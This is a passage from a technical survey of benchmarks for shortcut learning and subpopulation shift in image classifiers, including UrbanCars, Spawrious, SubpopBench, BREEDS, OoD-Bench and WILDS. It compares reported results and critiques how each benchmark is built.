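As in CelebA, wrong labels do the most damage in small groups. If 95% of images match and a tagging program gets the context wrong 5% of the time, about half of the images it places in the minority groups belong to the majority. Human tags can also contain systematic errors. Liang and Zou warn that Visual Genome's annotators may have labelled people as male by default when their gender was unclear. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of methods doesn't consider mislabelled attributes,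 and Bell and colleagues found that noise in the attribute labels makes K less reliable.

An automatic label may also be roughly right but misleading about what the model uses. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, studied a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars. They searched for image features that changed its prediction when edited. One was automatically named "tracks", which suggests that any visible rails would matter. The edited pictures showed that the feature was a view straight down a track receding into the distance. Sorting photographs by whether they contain rails would have put many of them into the wrong group.

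## Datasets with several shortcuts at once

Waterbirds and CelebA each test one spurious attribute, but a photograph usually contains several cues that could predict its label. For example, a photograph of a car in a city often includes both a street and a traffic light. If a training method stops a classifier from using the street, the classifier may still rely on the traffic light, and a test that only varies the background would not reveal this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, argues that such tests mainly confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut, not that it uses features relevant to the task, and that removing one shortcut can push a model towards another.

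A method that reduces a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. Detecting this requires a dataset with two recorded cues. Researchers train one classifier with ERM and another with a mitigation method that targets only the first cue, then compare them on images where only the second cue conflicts with the label. If the mitigated classifier does worse on these images, the method has increased reliance on the second cue. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset for this comparison in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They named the effect after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

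### Building UrbanCars

The task is to tell urban cars from country cars. The spurious attributes are the background and a second object beside the car. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) gives the recipe:

1. Sort the 196 models in Stanford Cars, a collection of car photographs, into urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, and country cars, such as pickups, vans and SUVs. Cut out each car with a segmentation program.
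2. Choose a background from Places. Urban backgrounds include alleys, crosswalks and petrol stations, and country backgrounds show roads through forests, fields or deserts. Leave out scenes that already contain people, cars or any of the objects in step 3.
3. Choose an object from LVIS, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. Urban objects are fire hydrants, parking meters, traffic lights, stop signs and street signs. Country objects are cows, horses and sheep.
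4. Paste the car into the centre at half the width of the image and the object to its right at a quarter of the width.
5. In the training set, make the background match the car 95% of the time. Do the same for the object, independently of the background.

Step 2 avoids a flaw of Waterbirds, where some backgrounds already contained birds. The training set has 4,000 cars of each type, so the two cues divide its 8,000 images as follows:

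| | Object matches the car | Object does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Background matches the car** | 7,220 (90.25%) | 380 (4.75%) |
| **Background does not match** | 380 (4.75%) | 20 (0.25%) |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these training images. Adding the object would not raise its accuracy, because when the two cues disagree, each is right half the time. When they agree, they are right on 7,220 of 7,240 images (99.7%), so a classifier that always trusts agreeing cues gets only 20 of those images wrong. In the validation and test sets, all eight combinations of car, background and object are equally common.

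Li and colleagues measure three gaps, each of which is the in-distribution accuracy minus the accuracy on one group of test images. In-distribution accuracy weights each group by its share of the training set. The background gap uses images where only the background doesn't match the car, the co-object gap uses images where only the co-occurring object doesn't match, and the combined gap uses images where neither matches. Worst-group accuracy would usually reflect only the images where neither cue matches, so it could hide a trade-off between the two cues.

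An ERM network had an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the co-object was, and 69.2 points lower, at about 28%, when both were.

### Fixing one cue at the expense of the other

Li and colleagues then tested several methods with labels for one cue, the other, or both. Besides group DRO, they used subsampling to equal group sizes and domain-independent training, which fits a separate final classifier for each value of the labelled cue. A negative gap means accuracy was higher than in-distribution accuracy.

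| | Labels given | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Co-object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| **Group DRO** | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| **Group DRO** | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| **Group DRO** | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| **Domain-independent** | Background | 94.7% | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
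| **Domain-independent** | Object | 94.2% | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| **Subsampling** | Background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| **Subsampling** | Object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |

With background labels alone, group DRO reduced the background gap to 4.2 points but raised the co-object gap from about 11 points to 26.9. Object labels alone had the reverse effect. The combined gap shrank in every row, so accuracy improved on the images where both cues are misleading. Labels for both cues reduced both gaps but lowered overall accuracy, most of all with subsampling, where it fell to 71.1%. The smallest of the eight groups has about 10 images, so cutting every group to that size would leave only about 80 of the 8,000 training images.

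Methods that guess the groups had a similar problem. Just Train Twice briefly trains a first model, then trains a final model with extra weight on the images the first one got wrong. On UrbanCars, the result depended on when the first model's training stopped. After one pass through the data, the first model mostly followed the background, and the final model had a background gap of 8.1 points and a co-object gap of 13.3. After two passes, the first model relied on both cues about equally, and the final model had a background gap of 23.3 points and a co-object gap of 5.3. Li and colleagues conclude that networks learn different shortcuts at different times, so a single early model cannot reveal them all.

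The paper's own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains three final classifiers, one on the original images, one on images with swapped backgrounds and one on images with swapped objects. Another classifier estimates which kind of image the input is and weights the three outputs accordingly. This reduced all three gaps to between 2 and 6 points. But the swaps were designed for the same two cues that the test varies, so the result doesn't show how the method would handle an unanticipated cue.

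### Why the other gap widens

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for a wider co-object gap than the apparent one, that the network relies more on the object. In images where only the object misleads, the background supports the right answer. A method that stops the network from using the background removes this support, so accuracy falls even if the object has no more influence than before. *MiMu*, which proposed another mitigation method in 2025, still described the interaction between shortcuts as unknown.

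Alavi proves this for a simplified linear model, in which a classifier adds up the evidence for and against the right answer. Let c, b and o be the strength of the evidence from the car, the background and the object. The classifier is right if the total is positive:

| | Using all three | After removing the background's influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the object misleads** | c + b − o | c − o |
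| **Only the background misleads** | c − b + o | c + o |
| **Both mislead** | c − b − o | c − o |

Suppose c is 2 and both b and o are 3. When only the object misleads, setting b to 0 lowers the total from 2 to −1, and a right answer becomes wrong. When both mislead, it raises the total from −4 to −1. In this model, removing a shortcut's influence never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy in some groups.

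The model also predicts that once the background has no influence, accuracy is the same whether only the co-object is misleading or the background is too. The results of Li and colleagues fit this well. With background labels, domain-independent training had a co-object gap of 27.0 points and a combined gap of 25.2, while subsampling had gaps of 36.4 and 35.8.

Averaging accuracy over both kinds of background cancels out the background's support, so it can reveal increased reliance on the object. On images with a misleading object, this average is about 57% for ERM, 54% for group DRO, 57% for subsampling and 69% for domain-independent training. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from losing the background's support. The exception is subsampling with object labels, which averaged about 32% on images with a misleading background, compared with 55% for ERM. This network seems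 to have relied more on the background, but it also had only about 800 training images left, which may have made it harder to learn the shapes of the cars.

Alavi tested the prediction on a version of Waterbirds with a copyright watermark as a second cue. Training on images with random backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomizing the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds, to 85.8% with random watermarks, and to 98.2% with both.

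The losses can be much larger with more cues. Alavi painted eight cues onto small photographs of cats and dogs and trained a network to ignore four of them. Accuracy fell by 42 points on images where only some of the other four cues were misleading. Whatever the mechanism, a method can therefore greatly reduce accuracy on images where the cue it removes would have helped.

### What it takes to reach 90%

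Alavi also rebuilt UrbanCars and compared more recent methods on it. ERM had an in-distribution accuracy of 98.5%, a combined gap of 61.4 points and a worst-group accuracy of 20.0%. The combined gap implies that accuracy averaged about 37% across the two types of car when neither cue matched, so one type must have been much harder than the other.

| | Extra information | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
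| **ERM** | None | 20.0% |
| **Most methods without group labels** | None | 23% to 32% |
| **PEEL with generated edits** | Edits suggested by the model's mistakes | 72.0% |
| **Group DRO** | Group labels for training and validation images | 80.5% |
| **Deep feature reweighting** | Group labels for validation images | 86.9% |
| **ShortcutProbe** | Class labels for validation images | 88.5% |
| **PEEL with exact edits** | The car, background and object as separate layers | 94.1% |

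Alavi's method, PEEL, replaces the suspected cues in the training images without changing the label. With the original image layers, it can swap a background without altering the car, but few real datasets include these layers. When image-editing software made the changes instead, accuracy dropped to 72.0%.

ShortcutProbe looks like the most practical of the strong methods because it needs no group labels, but its balanced validation set contains much of the same information. Neither cue matches the car in 250 of that set's 1,000 images, compared with 20 of the 8,000 training images. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the network's last layer, uses the same balanced set. Someone with ordinary data would first have to find hundreds of these mismatched images, such as city cars beside cows on country roads.

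Alavi's ERM network had a background gap of 8.3 points, about half the gap Li and colleagues found. Differences in training may explain some of the discrepancy, but the images also differ. Li and colleagues published the code for generating UrbanCars instead of the finished images, because they could not redistribute the photographs from Places. Alavi had to use a slightly different set of car outlines and replace 19 of the 10,000 cars. Small differences between scores from separately built copies therefore mean little.

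### How realistic is UrbanCars?

The pictures are obvious composites, with every car the same width and an animal or street sign always on its right. The labels are also debatable. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* lists the Aston Martin V8 Vantage coupe as an urban car but the convertible as a country car, which is probably a mistake. Many SUVs are also driven mostly in cities.

The least realistic part of the correlation is that the background and the object vary independently for each type of car. In real photographs, cows and field roads go together. A sedan in the countryside would usually have both a mismatched background and a mismatched object, whereas a sedan in an alley with a cow would be very rare. UrbanCars has 380 training images where only the background mismatches, 380 where only the object does, and 20 where both do. Real data would probably have relatively more images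 with two mismatches and fewer with one. The combined gap is therefore the most relevant of the three to an ordinary change of place, and it shrank in every comparison above. The single-cue gaps are more useful for finding out what a network has learned.

### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, probably because carton factories put their names on their product photos. None of the carton images in the validation set has one. To test whether networks use this cue, they laid a similar translucent watermark over every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W.

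The watermark raised a standard network's accuracy on cartons by 40 points but lowered its accuracy over all 1,000 classes from 76.1% to 49.4%. The rise is good evidence of a shortcut, since a watermark that only hid part of the picture would not make cartons easier to recognize. The overall fall is harder to interpret, because the average probability the network gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. Much of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the text covering the object or confusing the network in other ways.

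ImageNet-W provides weaker evidence of a trade-off between shortcuts than UrbanCars. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network on images with altered textures or swapped backgrounds. Either way, the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. They suggest that altering the texture preserves the strokes of the characters, and that swapping the background leaves the watermark in place because it lies over the carton. Their explanation is plausible, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference is three images.

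The correlation in ImageNet-W is more realistic than the one in UrbanCars because it arose when people collected pictures from the web. The test is still artificial, because no ordinary set of photographs has the same Chinese watermark on every image.

### Spawrious and its two kinds of correlation

Spawrious, the set of generated dog pictures, has only one spurious attribute, the background, but it can link several backgrounds to several breeds at once. Lynch and colleagues made two kinds of task from its four breeds and six backgrounds.

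In the one-to-one task, each breed has its own background during training. In the hard version, for example, most bulldogs are in the jungle and most dachshunds are on mountains. Each breed's background appears in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other, and the remaining images of all breeds show a beach. At test time, every bulldog is on a mountain and every dachshund is in snow, which was the labradors' training background. A classifier that used only the background would get every test image wrong.

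In the many-to-many task, each pair of breeds shares two backgrounds. In the hard version, all bulldogs and dachshunds are on beaches or in snow during training, and all labradors and corgis are on mountains or in deserts. The two pairs exchange backgrounds at test time. During training, the background narrows the answer down to two breeds, but the classifier has to look at the dog to choose between them. High training accuracy shows that the network has learned something about the dogs, but it may still need the background to tell a bulldog from a labrador. The training set has no minority groups for reweighting to emphasize.

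Each task comes in easy, medium and hard versions, which differ only in the pairing of breeds and backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues chose the pairings by how badly an ERM classifier did on them and give no theoretical reason for the differences. The order doesn't always hold for other networks or training settings. These are the average accuracies of ERM with ResNet-50, a larger network than the one in their main experiments:

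| | One-to-one: easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lynch and colleagues** | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |
| **Roder and Schweighofer** | 93.3% | 80.8% | 87.9% | 93.0% | 80.4% | 74.9% |
| **Alavi** | Not tested | Not tested | 79.6% | Not tested | Not tested | 61.3% |

In two of the four complete sets of results, counting each task separately, the medium version is harder than the hard one. The difference is clearer in Roder and Schweighofer's one-to-one results, where accuracy is seven points lower on medium than on hard. Accuracy on the hard one-to-one version also ranges from 71.3% to 87.9% for the same type of network and basic method, which is a wider range than the difference between most methods within a single study.

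### What generated images add and what they distort

Researchers can generate as many images of a rare combination as they want. Spawrious has 3,168 images for each pairing of dog breed and background it uses, whereas Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land.

But researchers control only what the sentence template mentions. Stable Diffusion may draw smaller dogs on mountains or fluffier ones in snow, so the dog's appearance may also depend on the background. The template also assigns fur colours regardless of breed, so the prompts describe white dachshunds as often as brown ones. The generated images sometimes didn't match the prompt, and some had no dog at all, which is why the caption filter was needed.

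Automatic editing was unreliable in Alavi's experiments. Even after a second model had approved the edits, only 14% to 43% of those meant to change the background changed its type, on the datasets where Alavi could check. The edits rarely damaged the main object. These figures are for edits to existing pictures, so they don't give an error rate for Spawrious, but they are a reason to check generated images against more than a caption.

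Generated pictures may also favour some models. Roder and Schweighofer tested CLIP on Spawrious without further training. On the hard many-to-many version, its worst-group accuracy was 79.9%, compared with 66.7% for the best method trained on the dataset. On Waterbirds, the same approach scored 31.5%, well below ERM's 74.9%, so CLIP doesn't ignore backgrounds in general. Roder and Schweighofer point out that dogs are common in the data used to train such models. Stable Diffusion also uses a CLIP model to process its prompts, so it may generate dogs that are especially easy for CLIP to recognize.

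The task remains hard for classifiers trained on a less familiar subject. Roder and Schweighofer used the many-to-many design to generate Spurious Vehicles, which shows sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickups in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. Worst-group accuracy was 9.5% for ERM and 4.8% for group DRO, both far below the 25% expected from guessing. Their own method, which pastes vehicles onto other backgrounds during training, reached 87.2%. As with UrbanCars, the method that did well relied on prior information about the misleading cue's location, since it assumes that the cue is in the background.

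### Shortcuts combined with other shifts

A classifier may meet a misleading cue and an unfamiliar kind of image at the same time. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, studied such combinations with 26 methods and over 100,000 trained models. They used three kinds of shift:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute predicts the label in 99% of training images but not at test time.
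- **Low data drift:** some attribute values are rare in training and common at test time.
- **Unseen data shift:** some attribute values appear only at test time.

They applied these shifts to different attributes of the same images in three synthetic datasets and two photo datasets, CelebA and the clothing collection DeepFashion. In one synthetic dataset, for example, the colour of a shape could predict its label while some background colours were missing from training. They also tested the methods on three real datasets with naturally occurring shifts: wildlife pictures, satellite images and tissue scans.

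Combined shifts were harder on average, but the spurious correlation had the largest effect. Adding either of the other shifts to it barely lowered accuracy further, and the spurious correlation alone was harder than the other two shifts together. This comparison rests mainly on CelebA and one synthetic dataset, because the others had too few suitable images. The strength of the correlation may also partly explain the result. A classifier that relies on a cue that fails in only 1% of training images already scores close to chance on a balanced test set, so another shift can't lower its accuracy much. With a weaker correlation, the other shifts might matter more.

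Pretraining on ImageNet was the most reliable remedy. It raised the average accuracy of a small standard network from 62.4% to 81.5% on the five arranged datasets and from 53.9% to 61.6% on the three real ones. Jeon and colleagues also recommend simple augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. Augmentation helped on the arranged datasets, but on the real ones, none of the four augmentation methods beat the standard network without pretraining. With pretraining, all four did, by 5 to 9 points.

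Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with others, which seems to contradict the trade-off in UrbanCars. But they never combined two spurious correlations, and they measured average accuracy on balanced test sets. That average can rise even if accuracy falls on images where only one cue is misleading, as long as it improves enough on images where both are. On UrbanCars, domain-independent training with background labels would look clearly successful by this measure, even though its co-object gap more than doubled.

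## Kinds of subpopulation shift and the suites that test them

A classifier that does badly on cows in the desert may be relying on the background, or its training data may contain too few deserts or too few cows. These causes need different remedies, and low worst-group accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. Yang and colleagues separate them with a formula, and their test suite, SubpopBench, compares training methods on datasets that differ in these respects.

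### One formula and four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues describe an image x by its core features and its attributes a, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label y into three factors:

$$P(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}}\cdot\underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}}$$

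The core term compares how often these core features occur in images with label y with how often they occur overall. The attribute term does the same for the background, among images with the same core features. The class term is the label's share of the data. The core term is assumed to stay the same between training and test, so any shift must come from the other two.

Suppose half of the training images show cows and half show camels, with grass behind 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels. If an animal on grass is too blurred to identify, the core term is 1. The attribute term for "cow" is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the class term is 0.5, so multiplying the three terms gives a 0.9 probability that the animal is a cow. If grass appears behind half of the cows and half of the camels at test time, the correct probability is 0.5.

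Yang and colleagues derive four basic kinds of shift from this formula. The table gives an invented training set of 1,000 images for each kind, assuming a test set with equal numbers of images in all four groups.

| | Cows on grass | Cows in desert | Camels on grass | Camels in desert | Problem in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spurious correlation** | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | Background predicts the animal |
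| **Attribute imbalance** | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 | Few deserts |
| **Class imbalance** | 450 | 450 | 50 | 50 | Few camels |
| **Attribute generalization** | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | No deserts |

The formula doesn't explain attribute imbalance well. In the example, deserts make up 10% of the backgrounds for both cows and camels, so the attribute term is 0.1/0.1 = 1 and doesn't change the answer. Yang and colleagues argue that a rare attribute lowers the model's confidence, but this doesn't follow if the attribute is unrelated to the label. A more likely reason for errors is that the network has only 100 desert images to learn what animals look like there.

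It also leaves out part of the problem with spurious correlations. If the animal is clearly visible and determines the label, knowing the label adds no information about the background, so the attribute term is again 1. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that classifiers use the spurious cue even on such easy tasks. The formula describes the best prediction for the training data, but a trained network may learn something else.

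### Where the datasets fall

Yang and colleagues measure spurious correlation with statistics such as Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no link between attribute and label to 1 for a perfect link. One of their measures of imbalance is the difference in share between the most and least common values.

| | Kinds of shift assigned | Cramér's V | Attribute gap | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | Spurious correlation, both imbalances | 0.87 | 48 points | 54 points |
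| **CelebA** | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 0.31 | 16 points | 70 points |
| **MetaShift** | Spurious correlation | 0.41 | 14 points | 13 points |
| **NICO++** | Both imbalances, attribute generalization | 0.20 | 17 points | 3 points |

The class gap in NICO++ looks small only because the dataset has 60 classes, which average 1.7% of the data each. Colored MNIST and UrbanCars would count as pure spurious correlations because both have roughly balanced labels and attribute values by design.

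Much of the difficulty with blond men in CelebA seems to come from a second kind of shift, class imbalance, because the dataset has few blond people overall. In one SubpopBench comparison without gender labels, resampling the images to balance hair colours raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 74.1%. Balancing the classes in Waterbirds raised it only from 69.1% to 70.0%. Class imbalance doesn't explain all of the difficulty in CelebA, though, since group DRO with gender labels reached 86.7% in the original experiments of Sagawa and colleagues.

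*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) describes such mixtures without sorting them into kinds. It uses the share of positive labels and, within each label, the share of examples whose attribute matches the label. In CelebA, 15% of the people are blond, 94% of the blond people are women, and 48% of the non-blond people are men. These three numbers determine the relative sizes of all four groups and show that the gender imbalance is almost entirely among blond people.

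### Groups that are missing from training

Suppose the first row of the table of counts had no cows in the desert instead of 50. The training data would still include deserts, but only with camels. Yang and colleagues classify such a case as attribute generalization. They do the same with their version of NICO++, which lacks only some combinations of class and context.

Other papers classify these shifts differently. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, use "unseen data shift" only when an attribute value never appears in training. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, call a missing combination a "compositional shift".

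The distinction matters because a missing combination is also the most extreme spurious correlation. If deserts appear only with camels in training, a desert rules out a cow, whereas a background that never appeared in training favours neither animal. Spawrious, in which dog breeds swap backgrounds at test time, also belongs in this category.

Reweighting cannot help when a group has no training examples. Mahajan and colleagues' method instead learns a separate contribution for each attribute and adds them up, so what it learns from cows on grass and camels in the desert can apply to cows in the desert. They prove that this works for certain unseen combinations, depending on which combinations the training data contain.

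### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

SubpopBench has six datasets of photographs, three of chest X-rays and three of text. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random settings for each of 20 methods, picked the setting that did best on validation data, and reran it three times. They repeated this with group labels for both training and validation, for validation only, and for neither, training over 10,000 models.

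Their main results use no group labels, which they consider the most realistic case. Methods that need groups then treat each class as a group, which makes some of them hard to distinguish. LISA and Mixup, which both train on blended images, score identically on all 12 datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ERM and three other methods.

| | Kinds of shift assigned | ERM | Resampling by class | Group DRO on classes | Deep feature reweighting |
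|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | Spurious correlation, both imbalances | 69.1% | 70.0% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| **CelebA** | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | 74.1% | 68.3% | 73.7% |
| **MetaShift** | Spurious correlation | 82.1% | 81.0% | 83.1% | 81.4% |
| **CheXpert** | Both imbalances | 41.7% | 74.3% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| **MIMIC-CXR** | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 67.5% | 67.4% | 67.1% |
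| **NICO++** | Both imbalances, attribute generalization | 35.0% | 30.6% | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| **Living17** | Attribute generalization | 27.7% | 31.4% | 31.1% | 26.3% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods help with spurious correlations and class imbalance, hardly help with attribute imbalance, and do not help with attribute generalization. Results on the two X-ray datasets support the point about class imbalance particularly well. In both datasets, the task is to predict whether a scan shows any disease, and the attributes are race and gender. The three methods gained more than 32 points on CheXpert, which has a class gap of 80 points, but all three did slightly worse than ERM on MIMIC-CXR, which has a class gap of 20 points.

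The evidence on spurious correlations is weaker. The large gain on Waterbirds came from deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on the balanced validation set. Balancing the classes in that set also balances the groups, so the method got the benefit of group labels without using them. CelebA has a large class imbalance. On MetaShift, where the classes are nearly balanced, the best method gained three points. Methods without group information may therefore have made less progress on spurious correlations than on the class imbalance that often accompanies them.

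In another experiment, Yang and colleagues balanced the data for either the network's feature extractor or its final classifier. Balancing the classifier's data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlation and by 11.9 on those dominated by class imbalance. It made no difference for attribute imbalance, but balancing the feature extractor's data raised accuracy there by 1.1 points. This fits the idea that a rare attribute leaves the network with too few examples to learn good features, though the gain is small. For attribute generalization, both changes lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

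### Choosing a model without group labels

Researchers usually decide when to stop training by checking worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires group labels. Yang and colleagues compared 14 criteria that don't require these labels. For each, they measured how far worst-group test accuracy at the chosen stopping point fell below that at the best possible one.

The best criterion was worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst. Using it lost 2.4 points on average, compared with 10.2 for overall accuracy. The difference was largest on CheXpert (0.4 points against 30.9) and also large on CelebA (5.0 against 18.6). It was small on MetaShift (1.5 against 1.9), as one would expect with balanced classes.

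But a classifier can have high worst-class accuracy and still rely on a shortcut. The made-up classifier that missed nearly every cow in the desert got 92% of all cows right, so its worst-class accuracy would not reveal the problem. Worst-class accuracy can reveal a shortcut on Waterbirds because the validation set is balanced, but it would not if the validation set were a random sample of the training data.

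### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Across the trained models, average accuracy on group-balanced data rose together with worst-group accuracy, but worst-class precision fell. Precision is the share of a model's answers of one kind that are correct. Take 1,000 invented scans, 100 of which show a disease:

| | Diseased scans found | False alarms among 900 healthy scans | Worst-class accuracy | Precision for "disease" |
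|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious model** | 70 | 18 | 70% | 80% |
| **Eager model** | 90 | 90 | 90% | 50% |

The model that flags disease more readily has higher worst-class accuracy, but half of its alarms are false. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a missed disease is compared with a needless follow-up. Yang and colleagues warn that a model with high worst-group accuracy can have very low precision in medical use.

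They also report a negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and call this a trade-off. But lower calibration error is better, so a negative correlation should mean that worst-group accuracy and calibration improve together. The evidence for a trade-off with precision is clearer.

### Unseen kinds of dog

Living17 comes from BREEDS, a suite that tests only for attribute generalization. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) built it to find out whether a classifier that has learned "dog" from poodles and terriers also recognizes Dalmatians. They merged ImageNet's classes into broader ones, then randomly split the original classes within each between training and test. This method needs no new or edited photographs.

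The groupings came from WordNet, a database that organizes words by meaning, and needed extensive changes. WordNet groups umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", although they look different, and its branch for dogs is 25 times the size of its branch for cats. Santurkar and colleagues regrouped the classes by appearance and made four tasks with 13 to 30 broad classes each. One of these, Living17, has 17 classes of living things, such as apes and bears, each containing four of the original classes.

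To check that the tasks were reasonable, they showed people training images from two broad classes, without naming the classes, and asked them to sort new images into the two groups. People did only slightly worse on unfamiliar subclasses than on familiar ones. On the full tasks, standard networks lost more than 30% of their accuracy in most cases. On the two-way sorting task, the best network did better than people on familiar subclasses but worse on unfamiliar ones.

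The comparison is not quite even, because people have seen Dalmatians before, and hiding the word "dog" doesn't remove that experience. The human results show that the broad classes make visual sense, but not that the training images contain enough information to recognize the missing subclasses.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried training methods meant to make networks less sensitive to noise or texture. These methods changed the share of accuracy a network kept on the new subclasses by at most a few percentage points. Retraining the last layer on images of the new subclasses recovered much more of the lost accuracy, though not all of it. The networks had therefore learned some features useful for recognizing animals they had never seen.

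The photographs are real, and any deployed classifier will have to classify varieties that were missing from its training set. But a test set containing only such varieties is less realistic.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, divide shifts into two kinds and measure how much of each a dataset contains. Let p be the training distribution, q the test distribution, and z a feature that doesn't determine the label, such as the background. S is the set of feature values that occur in only one of the two distributions, and T is the set of values that occur in both:

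$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Diversity shift measures how much of the data has feature values that are new or have vanished. Correlation shift measures how much the link between shared values and the label has changed. Both run from 0 to 1. For the invented cows and camels, the formulas give:

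| | Closest kind in Wiles and colleagues | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spurious correlation** | Spurious correlation | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Attribute imbalance** | Low-data drift | 0 | 0 |
| **Class imbalance** | No separate kind | Excluded by assumption | Excluded by assumption |
| **Attribute generalization** | Unseen data shift | 0.25 | 0 |

Neither measure detects attribute imbalance, because deserts occur in both the training and test sets and are unrelated to the animal in each. A dataset can therefore score zero on both measures and still be difficult. Ye and colleagues exclude class imbalance by assuming that each label is equally frequent in training and test, and they suggest reweighting datasets that violate this assumption.

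To find the feature z in real images, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training images from test images and use the features it learns. They checked this on coloured digits with a single training environment, and the estimates were rough but reflected the right kind of shift. When colour matched the label 10% of the time in training and 90% at test, the formula gives a correlation shift of 0.8 for colour alone, and their estimate was 0.67. When they made all the test digits blue, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93 and the correlation shift was zero.

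Most datasets they measured had mainly either diversity shift or correlation shift. They then compared ERM with 15 other methods on four datasets with mainly diversity shift, such as one containing photographs and sketches of the same kinds of objects, and on three with mainly correlation shift: Colored MNIST, a version of CelebA, and NICO. A method gained a point for each dataset on which it beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error, and lost a point for each on which it did worse than ERM by more than that.

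No method had a positive total in both groups. The two best methods for diversity shift each scored +2 there and −1 on correlation shift, while Group DRO scored −1 on diversity shift and +1 on correlation shift. These totals are a crude measure. On one dataset, ERM's standard error rounds to zero, so an accuracy gain of 0.1 percentage points earned a full point. Group DRO's advantage on correlation shift came entirely from Colored MNIST, where it scored 32.5% and ERM scored 29.9%.

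*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this division and treats diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift, an older term for a change in the inputs that leaves their relation to the labels unchanged.

### Shifts taken from practice

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets from real applications, chosen with the help of specialists, in which the training and test data differ as they might in actual use. It uses "domain generalization" for test data from new sources, such as another hospital, and "subpopulation shift" for test data from the same sources in different proportions. Under these definitions, the unseen dog breeds in BREEDS would be domain generalization, although the BREEDS title uses the term "subpopulation shift".

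| | Change at test time | Metric | ERM without the shift | ERM with the shift | Group DRO with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wildlife cameras** | New locations | F1 score | 47.0 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| **Tumour slides** | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| **Cell images** | New experiments | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| **Satellite images** | Later years, worst region | Accuracy | 48.6% | 32.3% | 30.8% |
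| **Online comments** | Worst demographic group | Accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% | 70.0% |

In WILDS, group DRO beat ERM only on the online comments dataset, the only one with a pure subpopulation shift. It did worse on the other nine, which all involve new sources, though some of the differences are small.

A model may do worse on wheat fields in North America than in Europe simply because the North American wheat grows more densely and is harder to count. To separate such differences in difficulty from the effect of the shift, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included the new source, where they had enough data, and tested both models on the same images. They couldn't do this for every dataset. The 92.2% for online comments is an average over all the test comments, so some of the 36-point gap may be due to harder comments.

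WILDS also left out several real shifts, including changes of location in object recognition for self-driving cars, because they caused no clear drop in accuracy. Requiring a large drop makes sense for a suite meant to help people develop better methods, but it means WILDS cannot show how often ordinary changes of place or time reduce accuracy.

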